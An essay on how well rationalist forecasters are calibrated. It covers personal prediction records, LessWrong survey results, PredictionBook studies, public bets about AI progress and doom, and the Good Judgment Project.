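The gap is 1.6 points, smaller than a perfectly calibrated person should count on. If each of 45 independent events has a 38.4% chance, the standard deviation of the number that happen is √(45 × 0.384 × 0.616), or about 3.3, so a miss of two or three events would be normal. With 630 predictions spread evenly over eleven groups, luck alone would produce an average gap of about 4 points. Grace's record is therefore consistent with perfect calibration.

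She was surprised, because she had used no careful method. She says she pulled numbers out of thin air and adjusted them until they felt right.

Her forecasts of her own behaviour were much worse. Adding the other 370 predictions, many of them about whether she would meet her work goals, raised the average gap to 6.25 points. She was overconfident about most of them, and she hardly ever did the things she gave herself a 40% chance of doing. Such forecasts are also odd because the forecaster can change the outcome. One Fatebook user, for example, gives a high probability to finishing a piece of work that day and then does it to protect their Brier score.

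A reader of Grace's results pointed out another way a good chart can mislead. Suppose only 60% of the predictions someone makes with 80% confidence come true. They could start saying 80% about things they are nearly sure of, which would bring the average for that group back up without improving the individual forecasts. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would penalise this.

Grace's track record shows that a habitual forecaster can be very well calibrated, but there is no record of her calibration before she began forecasting, so it is unclear whether the habit improved it.

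When Gwern wrote up his experience, he had made more than 1,600 predictions, of which about 380 had been settled. At first he was overconfident about claims he gave 95% or more, and underconfident about those he gave between 60% and 90%. He thought he had learned his lesson but admitted that he would need many more predictions to show it. His subjective impression was that he had also become more sceptical of pundits, relied more on how often similar things had happened before, and finally took seriously that projects overrun. He didn't notice it helping him keep resolutions, and the research and careful thinking took a lot of his time.

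### Testing LessWrong's readers

LessWrong's yearly surveys tested many more people, most of whom had not chosen to keep a record. In 2012 Alexander asked them to guess the year Thomas Bayes was born (1701) and to say how likely their guess was to be within 20 years. In his *2012 survey results*, people who were about 50% sure were right 17% of the time, and those who were about 80% sure were right 36% of the time. Alexander called the results atrocious. He found the same pattern among the roughly 210 people who had at least two years on the site and some standing there.

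A year earlier, a similar question about Newton's *Principia* had given results that he considered pretty good. The community is unlikely to have lost its calibration in twelve months. A commenter pointed out that even a thousand people's answers to one question are a sample of only one question.

In a quiz where the obvious answer is right eight times out of ten, and nobody can tell which two questions are traps, a perfectly calibrated player gives the obvious answer 80% every time. If a survey uses just one of these questions and it is a trap, every such player will be 80% sure and wrong, and will look badly overconfident. With any of the other eight, they will all look underconfident. The question about Bayes seems to have been a trap. The median guess was 1780, and one reader suggested that people had worked from the date of his famous essay, which was published after his death.

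By 2014 the survey had ten calibration questions. *2014 Survey Results* reports 1,503 respondents, and a LessWrong user analysed the 1,141 who had filled in the calibration questions properly. On average they expected to get 4.79 questions right and got 4.40, which made them overconfident by about 4 percentage points. The user thought this was less overconfidence than researchers usually find, but had no published figures to hand. When someone's stated probability was 10 points higher, the answer was 9.1 points more likely to be right.

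The results for subgroups are more useful for judging whether the community taught people anything:

| Group | People | Questions expected right | Questions actually right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,141 | 4.79 | 4.40 | 0.39 |
| Read Yudkowsky's main essays | 357 | 4.69 | 4.46 | 0.23 |
| Attended a CFAR workshop | 91 | 4.42 | 4.27 | 0.15 |
| High scores on IQ or college entrance tests | 260 | 5.14 | 4.99 | 0.15 |
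| High standing on LessWrong | 127 | 4.98 | 4.83 | 0.14 |

People with closer ties to the community were less overconfident, as one would expect if the community taught calibration. But those with high test scores did as well as those who had attended a workshop, so the workshops may have attracted people who would have done well anyway. The relationship was also weak. The correlation between overconfidence and a combined measure of involvement was −0.085, so involvement accounts for less than 1% of the variation in overconfidence. One question about a best-selling video game, which only 7% answered correctly, was enough to produce the whole gap among people with high standing.

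### Experience on PredictionBook

Rethink Priorities' study compares people by how much they practised. It measures overconfidence by how far someone's forecasts would have to move towards 50% to get the best possible Brier score. For someone whose overconfidence is 48%, for example, forecasts of 90% should have been about 71%.

| Predictions made | Users | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score after correcting overconfidence |
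|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 48% | 0.245 | 0.220 |
| 2–4 | 545 | 39% | 0.228 | 0.209 |
| 5–10 | 258 | 31% | 0.212 | 0.199 |
| 11–25 | 182 | 22% | 0.190 | 0.184 |
| 26–100 | 170 | 11% | 0.167 | 0.165 |
| More than 100 | 76 | 6% | 0.153 | 0.152 |

People who made one prediction did hardly better than someone who always says 50%. The most active users did far better. Overconfidence explains only about a quarter of the difference, since correcting for it shrinks the gap between the top and bottom rows from 0.092 to 0.068. Most of the active users' advantage must have come from knowing more about their questions or choosing easier ones.

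Each row of the table describes different people, so the apparent learning curve doesn't show that anyone improved. The study also followed users over time, which showed that most of the difference between rows was there from the start. Those who went on to make at least 50 predictions scored 0.159 on their first ten, already much better than the 0.212 of people who gave up after five to ten. They scored 0.153 on their next forty.

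Some of the persistent users' improvement came from the questions. Everyone who had forecast the persistent users' first ten questions averaged 0.145 on them, so those questions were fairly easy. On the next forty, everyone's average was 0.142. That is an improvement of 0.003, compared with 0.006 for the persistent users, which leaves very little to credit to practice.

A longer comparison gives some evidence that practice helped, though the study's conclusion on whether practice makes perfect was "maybe". Users with more than 100 predictions scored 0.153 on their first 50 and 0.156 on their last 50, where lower is better. The later questions seem to have been harder, since the average for everyone who forecast them was 0.156, compared with 0.147 for the earlier ones. The experienced users therefore went from slightly worse than average to average.

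The study may also have been wrong to count predictions made instead of predictions resolved. Forecasters learn when a question resolves, and many users had made their last 50 predictions before they knew the outcomes of their first 50. One forecaster who commented on the study thought their own predictions had become decent only after about 100 had resolved. Other users may have practised before they joined.

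The evidence that short training helps is better than the evidence that keeping score for years helps. The Good Judgment Project could compare volunteers who took its course with volunteers who did not, whereas PredictionBook's users chose whether to join, what to forecast and when to stop.

### From housemates to AI

Even a real gain in calibration might not carry over to forecasts about AI. Soon after PredictionBook appeared, LessWrong users argued about whether calibration transfers between fields. One said that a person's good results in one field would not make him trust their calibration in another. Gwern disagreed, arguing that calibration is about knowing how ignorant you are, and that someone who can recognise their own ignorance can move their forecasts towards 50% on any topic. About 240 of his own predictions had been judged by then, and he had noticed no particular differences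 between topics. The other user conceded that he had no data.

Grace's spreadsheet now provides some evidence against Gwern's view. She was very well calibrated about the world around her but poorly calibrated about her own plans, even though she recorded both kinds of forecast in the same spreadsheet over the same years. If her skill at making forecasts about her housemates did not carry over to her work goals, it is hard to assume that it will carry over to machine intelligence. Gwern's results in the Good Judgment Project, which ranged from the top eighth of his group to the bottom quarter, don't settle the question either.

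People predicting daily life can also use repeated experience that people forecasting AI don't have. Grace had seen her housemates on hundreds of evenings, which could inform even a careless guess about them.

People who forecast AI also have trouble checking their calibration. Another PredictionBook user noticed that Gwern had made about a dozen forecasts about AI, some with deadlines up to a hundred years away. Almost none could be judged yet. The forecasts were also closely related, and someone who is wrong about general AI arriving by 2030 is likely to be wrong about nearby dates for the same reason. A dozen such forecasts may therefore provide only one or two independent tests.

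The nearest thing to a test is how people did on questions that took years to resolve. On PredictionBook, forecasts made more than five years ahead had a better average Brier score (0.140) than forecasts for the coming year (0.162). This probably reflects the questions, since people tend to ask long-range questions about dramatic events that are unlikely to happen, and it is easy to score well by doubting them. They did not doubt them enough. Events happened less often than users expected, and the shortfall grew with distance. The study fitted a correction to the forecasts made more than five years ahead:

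corrected forecast = 0.859 × forecast − 0.109

The long-range formula turns 50% into 32%, and 80% into 58%. For forecasts of less than a year, 50% becomes 45%. The long-range formula is based on only a few per cent of the data, and the study advises treating it as a rough sign of the direction in which people erred.

On Metaculus, the study could only examine the community prediction on 798 questions, so it could not compare experienced users with beginners. The community prediction was underconfident, whereas PredictionBook's users had been overconfident. This doesn't show that individual Metaculus users were more modest, because combining many people's forecasts tends to make them less extreme. On both sites, events further in the future happened less often than forecast. If the same bias affects AI timelines, forecast dates for dramatic developments will tend to be too early. It is uncertain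 whether it does, because the questions were mostly about other subjects.

Practice with probabilities can still help with AI in a more limited way, by keeping a person's forecasts consistent over time. Gwern mentions AI as a case for a method that starts with the chance that something will ever happen and the last date by which it could. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to advanced AI arriving within 40 years, spread evenly over that period, and 20% to its never arriving. If 20 years pass without it, half of the 80% is gone. The chance that it will ever arrive falls to 40 / (40 + 20), or 67%, but the chance that it will arrive in the next ten years rises from 20% to 20 / 60, or 33%. A forecaster who has waited a long time should therefore be less confident that AI is coming at all but more inclined to expect it soon, and few people would get both adjustments right by intuition.

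Forecasters can also avoid this problem by practising on AI questions that resolve quickly. Sage runs a yearly survey in which people forecast AI developments. One AI alignment researcher used PredictionBook to record forecasts of his team's experiments but found it clunky, so he moved the team to Fatebook as soon as it came out. Those forecasts are about what researchers will find when they look inside a neural network, and they resolve in weeks or months.

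## Public bets about AI

Between 2017 and 2022, members of the rationalist community made four well-known public bets about AI. Their posts record the terms, the negotiations and the concessions. A public bet is harder to abandon after embarrassing results than a private spreadsheet of forecasts, because an opponent who wins will expect to be paid.

### The case for betting

The slogan came from Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, where Hanson and Caplan also teach. In autumn 2012, the election forecaster Nate Silver offered to bet on his presidential forecast, and the public editor of *The New York Times*, which carried his blog, objected. Tabarrok (2012) defended Silver in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, arguing that pundits usually lose nothing by exaggerating, but that exaggerating would cost them money if they had to bet at the odds they announced.

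Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market for New York Times Pundits* quotes his unusual scheme for doing this. The newspaper would bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choose his side at random, and tell him about the bet only after the election, so he would have no reason to root for either candidate. He would break even on average whatever he forecast, but a bad forecast would make his likely gains and losses larger. If the contract pays one dollar and its price is the probability he announced, his average squared gain or loss equals his expected Brier score. A forecaster who dislikes risk would therefore do best by announcing what he believes.

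Economists were already promoting betting. A contributor to Econlib (2013) who agreed with Tabarrok credited Hanson, Caplan and Julian Simon, an economist famous for a 1980 bet on the price of metals. A blogger "on the margins of the LessWrong community" soon repeated the slogan in Discover's *Nate Silver will tax your crap* and reported having bet on the 2012 election.

The odds two people accept show only an upper or lower limit on each person's credence. Suppose one person pays another $12 for a promise of $100 if some event happens. The buyer expects to profit only if they think the event is more than 12% likely, and the seller only if they think it is less likely than that. The buyer could accept this bet whether they thought the chance was 13% or 90%. If they also state their credences, say 16% for the buyer and 8% for the seller, then any price between $8 and $16 suits them both, and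 at $12 each expects to gain $4.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Those were the credences in a wager between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does. They had argued about it in November 2021, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out the terms the following February. They bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and keep to the time limits.

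Christiano gave this 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano invited him to go higher, then treated the figure as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests.

They staked no money. Christiano proposed to keep score in bits of "epistemic credit", using the ratio between the probabilities that each had given to whatever happened:

If an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

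If none does: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

Someone who had trusted both men equally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, or Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight without one. A reader thought these changes were far too large for a question that neither man had studied closely, and suggested ratios of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano agreed that hardly updating at all would be reasonable.

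In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers. Christiano confirmed that an AI had met the terms.

The wording had already caused some trouble. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which is after the 2025 contest. Traders in the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, which uses play money, argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

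Yudkowsky won, although he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. On this one question, his Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he described the wager as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

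He had also seen that AI might win a gold medal easily, because some years' problems suit machines better than others and the terms gave AI several contests to try. Something like this happened in 2025. The research group Epoch AI examined that year's problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the AI systems solved were rated 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. A Google system had already solved a problem rated 40 the year before, so Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) treats the medal as evidence of better reliability more than of new abilities.

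Neither system solved the sixth problem, which counted as the "hardest" under Christiano's rule, so the outcome he had given a 4% chance did not happen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), thought this made the overall result not entirely clear.

### Alexander's five pictures

Alexander's *My Bet* (2022) turned his disagreement with a reader called Vitor about image generators into a wager. In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw all the objects in a complicated request but often combined them wrongly, for instance by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such mistakes. Vitor thought they happened because DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that fixing them might be as hard as building human-level AI.

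The bet covered five pictures, including a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five pictures, at least one attempt got every detail right. Gwern, the PredictionBook user, would rule on any dispute.

Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. His readers disagreed so loudly that Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labelling company called Surge, had his professional labellers check. They accepted the cat. But the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the farmer's red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) tells the rest of the story:

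| Date | Model | Pictures right | Who graded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Chen's team |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Chen's team |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

The first two rows concern the same pictures. Forecasters found the grading as hard to predict as the technology. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. The community gave this a 90% chance, but the question resolved as no.

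Alexander won the bet because its terms allowed three years, but his original forecast of "a few months" was far too optimistic. Even by his own later grading, models took about two and a half years.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of such systems, argued instead that success on a few prompts does not show that AI has mastered compositionality, the skill of assembling a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander himself had published a counterexample, in which GPT-4o failed when asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. Alexander thinks this is a limit like a person's working memory and that deeper pattern-matching eventually amounts to understanding. The five pictures cannot settle this dispute, but they do count against Vitor's prediction that models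 of this kind would keep failing at such tasks.

### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a LessWrong post gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous in three to seven years, and called on the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett, who had written one of Metaculus' questions about AGI, and Tamay Besiroglu thought the claim much too strong. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven milestones would be reached by a set deadline. Anyone who disagreed could choose even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or odds of three to one in the pair's favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

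Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the later one. Helm-Burger could expect to profit only if he put the chance of two or more milestones by 2030 above 75%. Any lower estimate favored the other side, so Barnett could take that bet even though he said he would probably lose it.

Readers objected that the offer did not contradict the post, since someone who gives an event a 30% chance has no reason to accept odds that require 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a serious chance within a few years should give the milestones a far higher one. The original poster said software could become dangerous while robots still struggled with dishes, but took the even-odds offer seriously and retracted the post as unconstructive.

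Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both long before the first deadline. Barnett did not think he had lost yet. He expected to, and did not want to win on a technicality. By then he had gone back over the milestones one by one:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test | The trend already pointed above 90% within a few years |
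| A training run of 10³⁰ operations, or one needing $1 billion of hardware | Likely within 3.5 years if computing use kept doubling every six months |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest coding problems in a test called APPS | Incorrect programs could pass |
| Olympiad gold | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
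| A robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher at near-human speed | Still a sound bet |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Barnett had written precise terms for the bet but relied on what other people wrote about the tests. The best earlier score on MATH, 6.9%, had made it look very hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small language model. He downloaded the problems only after a newer model did surprisingly well and he saw that he might lose. He then found that an online calculator could solve some of them.

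Barnett's loss changed his forecasts by different amounts depending on what he meant by AGI. For an AI that scores very highly on college exams, his median date moved from about 2030 to 2025. For one that radically transforms human life, it moved from about 2070 to 2047. A reader argued that he should now accept the original post's timeline of three to seven years. Barnett declined because he expected regulation, wars and other disruptions to delay the transformation of the economy after AI achieved good test scores.

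Another reader wondered why so few people had accepted such favourable terms, when dozens or hundreds of LessWrong users with short timelines must have seen them. Perhaps those users were less confident in short timelines than they said. Barnett thought it was because few had noticed how weak the tests were. The payoff was also poor. Helm-Burger stood to gain $500 on a stake of $1,500 after nearly eight years, a return of less than 4% a year even if he was certain to win, and by then much of that money might no longer matter to him.

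### The end of the world by 2030

Someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect if they win, so Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed that Caplan, the optimist, would pay first. Under the terms published in January 2017 (Caplan 2017), Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. The world does not count as ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

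Let *p* be Yudkowsky's probability of doom and *r* the real interest rate, meaning interest above inflation. He gets $100 now and expects to repay 200 × (1 − *p*) in 13 years. Discounted to 2017, that repayment is worth 200 × (1 − *p*) / (1 + *r*)¹³. Setting it equal to 100 gives the probability at which he breaks even:

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2

| Real interest rate | Value in 2017 of $200 in 2030 | Break-even chance of doom |
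|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | 50% |
| 3% | $136 | 27% |
| 5.5% | $100 | about 0% |

A person who accepts these terms might think doom more likely than not, or might merely be used to paying high interest.

The wager is even less informative if Yudkowsky can borrow elsewhere. The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Caplan's post, asked how the wager differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends. If Yudkowsky borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation, he would owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and he would still owe nothing if the world ended. The bank loan is therefore better for him however likely he thinks doom is. Caplan does better with the wager than with a 3% investment, because both are worthless to him if everyone dies. He called the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

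Yudkowsky didn't make the bet with Caplan to earn money. He said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan had kept winning, so he had jokingly decided to use Caplan's luck to benefit humanity. He warned readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view, though he admitted it might mean something that survival until 2030 was the most he had felt he could ask for.

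Repayment is uncertain even if the world survives. One commenter thought the main question was whether both men, or their heirs, would remember the debt and bother to settle it.

Shorter deadlines reduce the interest problem. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Greg Colbourn $250. Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Over four years at 3% interest, the break-even chance of doom is about 44%, compared with 27% for Yudkowsky's bet. Colbourn is in effect paying at least 19% a year above inflation, so cheap credit is not a plausible motive, though publicity for his cause could be.

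Caplan added that he thinks everyone who believes in AI doom should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, but that he had never met one who claimed to be doing so. Many could not borrow on good terms. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027*, one person reported that the only loans available to them charged about 10% interest and required cryptocurrency as collateral. Borrowing is also risky for someone who puts the chance of doom at 50%, because by their own estimate they are as likely as not to survive and have to repay the debt.

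Yudkowsky has made at least one bet that is better evidence of his beliefs. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post gave Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would expect to profit only if he gives this outcome less than a 1% chance. He could think it that unlikely either because he expects such an AI to be fatal or because he doubts anyone will build it.

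### How betting narrowed the questions

Turning a disagreement into a bet is hard, because each side has a reason to look for loopholes and both must accept the final wording. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how smoothly AI would transform the world, but could not find a clean test that would pay out in time. Yudkowsky suggested events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period at some point before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, in which case he would be paid just before the end. They settled for a bet on a mathematics contest, which Christiano said had little bearing on whether progress would be continuous.

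Barnett and Besiroglu used tests for a similar reason. People who expected a sudden takeoff and people who expected a gradual one could agree that AI would do well on benchmarks first, even if they disagreed about its effect on the economy. University researchers had written the tests, and the Olympiad dates from 1959. The bettors added the odds, deadlines and rules for disputed cases.

Other people reused those rules. Barnett and Besiroglu took their Olympiad criteria from Christiano, and Alexander's bet became a question on Metaculus and in the Astral Codex Ten forecasting contest. Rationalists also took wording from forecasting sites. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a 2023 wager, judged by Mowshowitz, on terms similar to those of a Metaculus question.

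Longer and broader wagers are possible if the opponents trust each other. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if AI's effects on the economy are dramatic enough by the end of 2044. One condition concerns a fourfold change in the world's real output, and, unusually, Caplan himself will judge whether it is plausible that this happened. Caplan's other AI wager, with Barnett, is more conventional. After ChatGPT got a D on one of his midterms, Caplan promised in *AI Bet!* to give an AI his six most recent midterm exams by 30 January 2029.

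### Small stakes and reputations

The stakes in these wagers are small, so Tabarrok's tax is very low. A commenter on the 2017 bet scoffed at people who demonstrate their sincerity about humanity's fate with sums that are trivial next to their income. Sumner answered that the money matters little if two prominent people go on record in a way that others notice. Helm-Burger said that he bet to show he took his beliefs seriously, and that the money would barely affect his life. The economist Eli Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, agreed with critics that the payoff is largely pride, and saw nothing wrong with that.

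People may avoid useful bets if their reputation is the real stake. Barnett worried that losing would destroy his credibility, though he had never been very confident of winning. A reader reassured him that making the bet was virtuous in itself. Similarly, Caplan's "Bettor's Oath", quoted in Econlib (2013), commits the winner not to shame the loser, who has shown more honour than people who only talk.

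The economist Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, feared that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas, and suggested that scholars' investments were their real bets. Caplan replied on Econlib that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when corrected. He also argued that an investment portfolio combines many questions. Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* explains that someone who correctly expects unemployment to fall has no reason to buy shares if the market expects the same, but could still profit by betting against a person who disagrees.

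A record of bets is a poor measure of calibration because bettors choose both their questions and their opponents. A well-calibrated person who takes only even-money bets they are 80% sure of winning should lose about one in five. Caplan had won every public bet he had settled by 2017, which impressed Yudkowsky. One of Caplan's readers thought his real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets.

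## The Good Judgment Project and its volunteers from the blogs

From 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers, some of them from LessWrong, forecast world events for IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. Unlike bettors, they did not write their own questions.

### Matheny's tournament

Intelligence analysts often have to forecast events with little data. According to IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), these forecasts generally came from individual experts or small groups. Through ACE, the agency wanted to find better ways to question many people and combine their answers.

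Jason Matheny conceived and managed the programme. When the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, promoted him to director of IARPA, it credited the programme with making geopolitical forecasts more than 50% more accurate (ODNI 2015). Matheny had been a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, from 2009 to 2010. The biography published with *Government driven science and technology* (2016), his talk at an effective altruism conference, says his work at the institute focused on existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction. The institute later advised IARPA on the same subject.

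Matheny was therefore less of an outsider than one user suggested in the 2022 argument over Yudkowsky's influence, but he traces his interest in forecasting to academic psychology. In the Statecraft interview *How to Predict the Future* (2023), he says it began when he read Tetlock's 2005 book on political experts. Tetlock had been running small forecasting tournaments since the 1980s. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015), he recalls that neither liberals nor conservatives had foreseen where Mikhail Gorbachev would take the Soviet Union, yet almost all of them could explain it afterwards.

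Matheny didn't want to guess which forecasting method was best, so he had research teams compete on the same questions. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page lists five lead contractors, including the University of California, Berkeley. Tetlock and Mellers's Good Judgment Project represented both Berkeley and the University of Pennsylvania. The team from Draper, an engineering laboratory, gave extra weight to analysts who had been accurate in a particular field. A team from the contractor Jacobs looked for volunteers on SciStarter, a website for amateur scientists.

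George Mason University's team, DAGGRE, included Robin Hanson. Its forecasters edited a shared probability and earned or lost points depending on whether they had moved it towards the truth. They could also forecast how one event would affect another, such as how much more likely a country would be to leave the euro if its government fell. Hanson had hoped to demonstrate this kind of market nine years earlier. His post *Announcing* reports that DAGGRE had closed and that IARPA was funding a successor, SciCast, to forecast science and technology. The funding came through another programme that Matheny managed, and SciCast was close to the betting on scientific questions that Hanson had proposed two decades earlier.

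### What the forecasters had to predict

IARPA asked 100 to 150 questions a year about politics and economics, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012 or whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. In the first two years, the average question stayed open for 102 days and the longest for 418. Forecasters could change their answers as often as they liked, and the project averaged their Brier scores over every day a question was open.

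One question in September 2011 was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the share of past four-month periods with such deaths, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, on the project's scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. A constant forecast of 15% would have produced the same score. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31. The project needed hundreds of questions because good methods can produce worse scores on any single one.

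### Training, teams and superforecasters

The researchers randomly assigned the project's 2,246 first-year participants to receive no training, training in building scenarios, or training in probability. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, work alone but see others' forecasts, join a team, or trade in a prediction market. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. It worked better than the scenario course, so the researchers kept it for the second year.

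They also put the 60 best forecasters from the first year in five elite teams. These were the first superforecasters. The second year's average Brier scores, on questions that stayed open for at least a month, show how the groups compared:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
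| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered forecasters' error by 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. Superforecasters had about half the error of untrained people working alone, and were as accurate in a question's first week as those people were in its last.

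The evidence for training and teamwork is strong because the researchers assigned both at random. *Developing expert political judgment*, which covers all four years, found that a training course lasting less than an hour reduced Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Part of the gain may have come from effort, since trained people also updated their forecasts more often, but the 2014 paper found a benefit from training after controlling for the number of updates.

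The reason the superforecasters were so good is less clear, because the researchers selected them for accuracy, gave them a flattering title and put them in teams with one another, all at once. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) wanted future experiments to find out how well superforecasters would have done without the title. Luck can't explain most of their success, though, because they didn't fall back towards the average in the second year.

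### Combining the answers

The project's official forecasts came from an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average away from 50%, a step called extremizing. The journalist David Brooks gave an example in a column reprinted with Tetlock's short course. If three top forecasters all put the chance that Italy will keep the euro at 70%, but for different reasons, the algorithm might raise the forecast to 90%.

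The logic is easiest to follow in odds. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Suppose each forecaster began at 50% and reached 70% using evidence that the other two had not seen. Someone with all three pieces of evidence should multiply the odds:

(7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 12.7, or a probability of about 93%

If all three had read the same newspaper article, the right answer would still be 70%. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much information the forecasters have in common, which nobody knows exactly.

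Tetlock and colleagues credited this kind of statistical aggregation with a 35% improvement over a simple average, and recruitment, training and better working conditions with roughly 10% each. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added. They suggest that the largest gain came from combining people's forecasts statistically, a benefit that someone practising alone on PredictionBook doesn't get.

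The project beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Tetlock has also said that it beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%. A LessWrong user complained in 2016, in *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, that the details were "oddly elusive". The user could not find the teams' Brier scores or establish whether "10% better" meant a Brier score 10% lower. IARPA (2017) later released millions of the project's forecasts for anyone to analyse.

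### Recruiting on the blogs

In August 2011 a LessWrong user called XFrequentist posted the project's appeal for volunteers under the title *[LINK] Get paid to train your rationality*. The organisers offered participants $150 a year and a chance to discover their forecasting "batting average". XFrequentist asked, "Could that be any more LessWrong-esque?"

About five people in the discussion said the project had accepted them, and others surely joined without mentioning it. Even if twenty others joined for each of those five, LessWrong would have supplied about 105 people, or under 5% of the first year's participants. The figure of twenty is only an illustration, because nobody has published a count of LessWrong members among the volunteers or the superforecasters. The organisers promised not to reveal forecasters' identities, so such a count would be difficult even with the public data.

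Another notice followed in May 2012. Peter Wildeford, who later co-founded Rethink Priorities, posted one for the third season in December 2013. The site's users discussed the project only occasionally, perhaps because they preferred science and technology to foreign elections.

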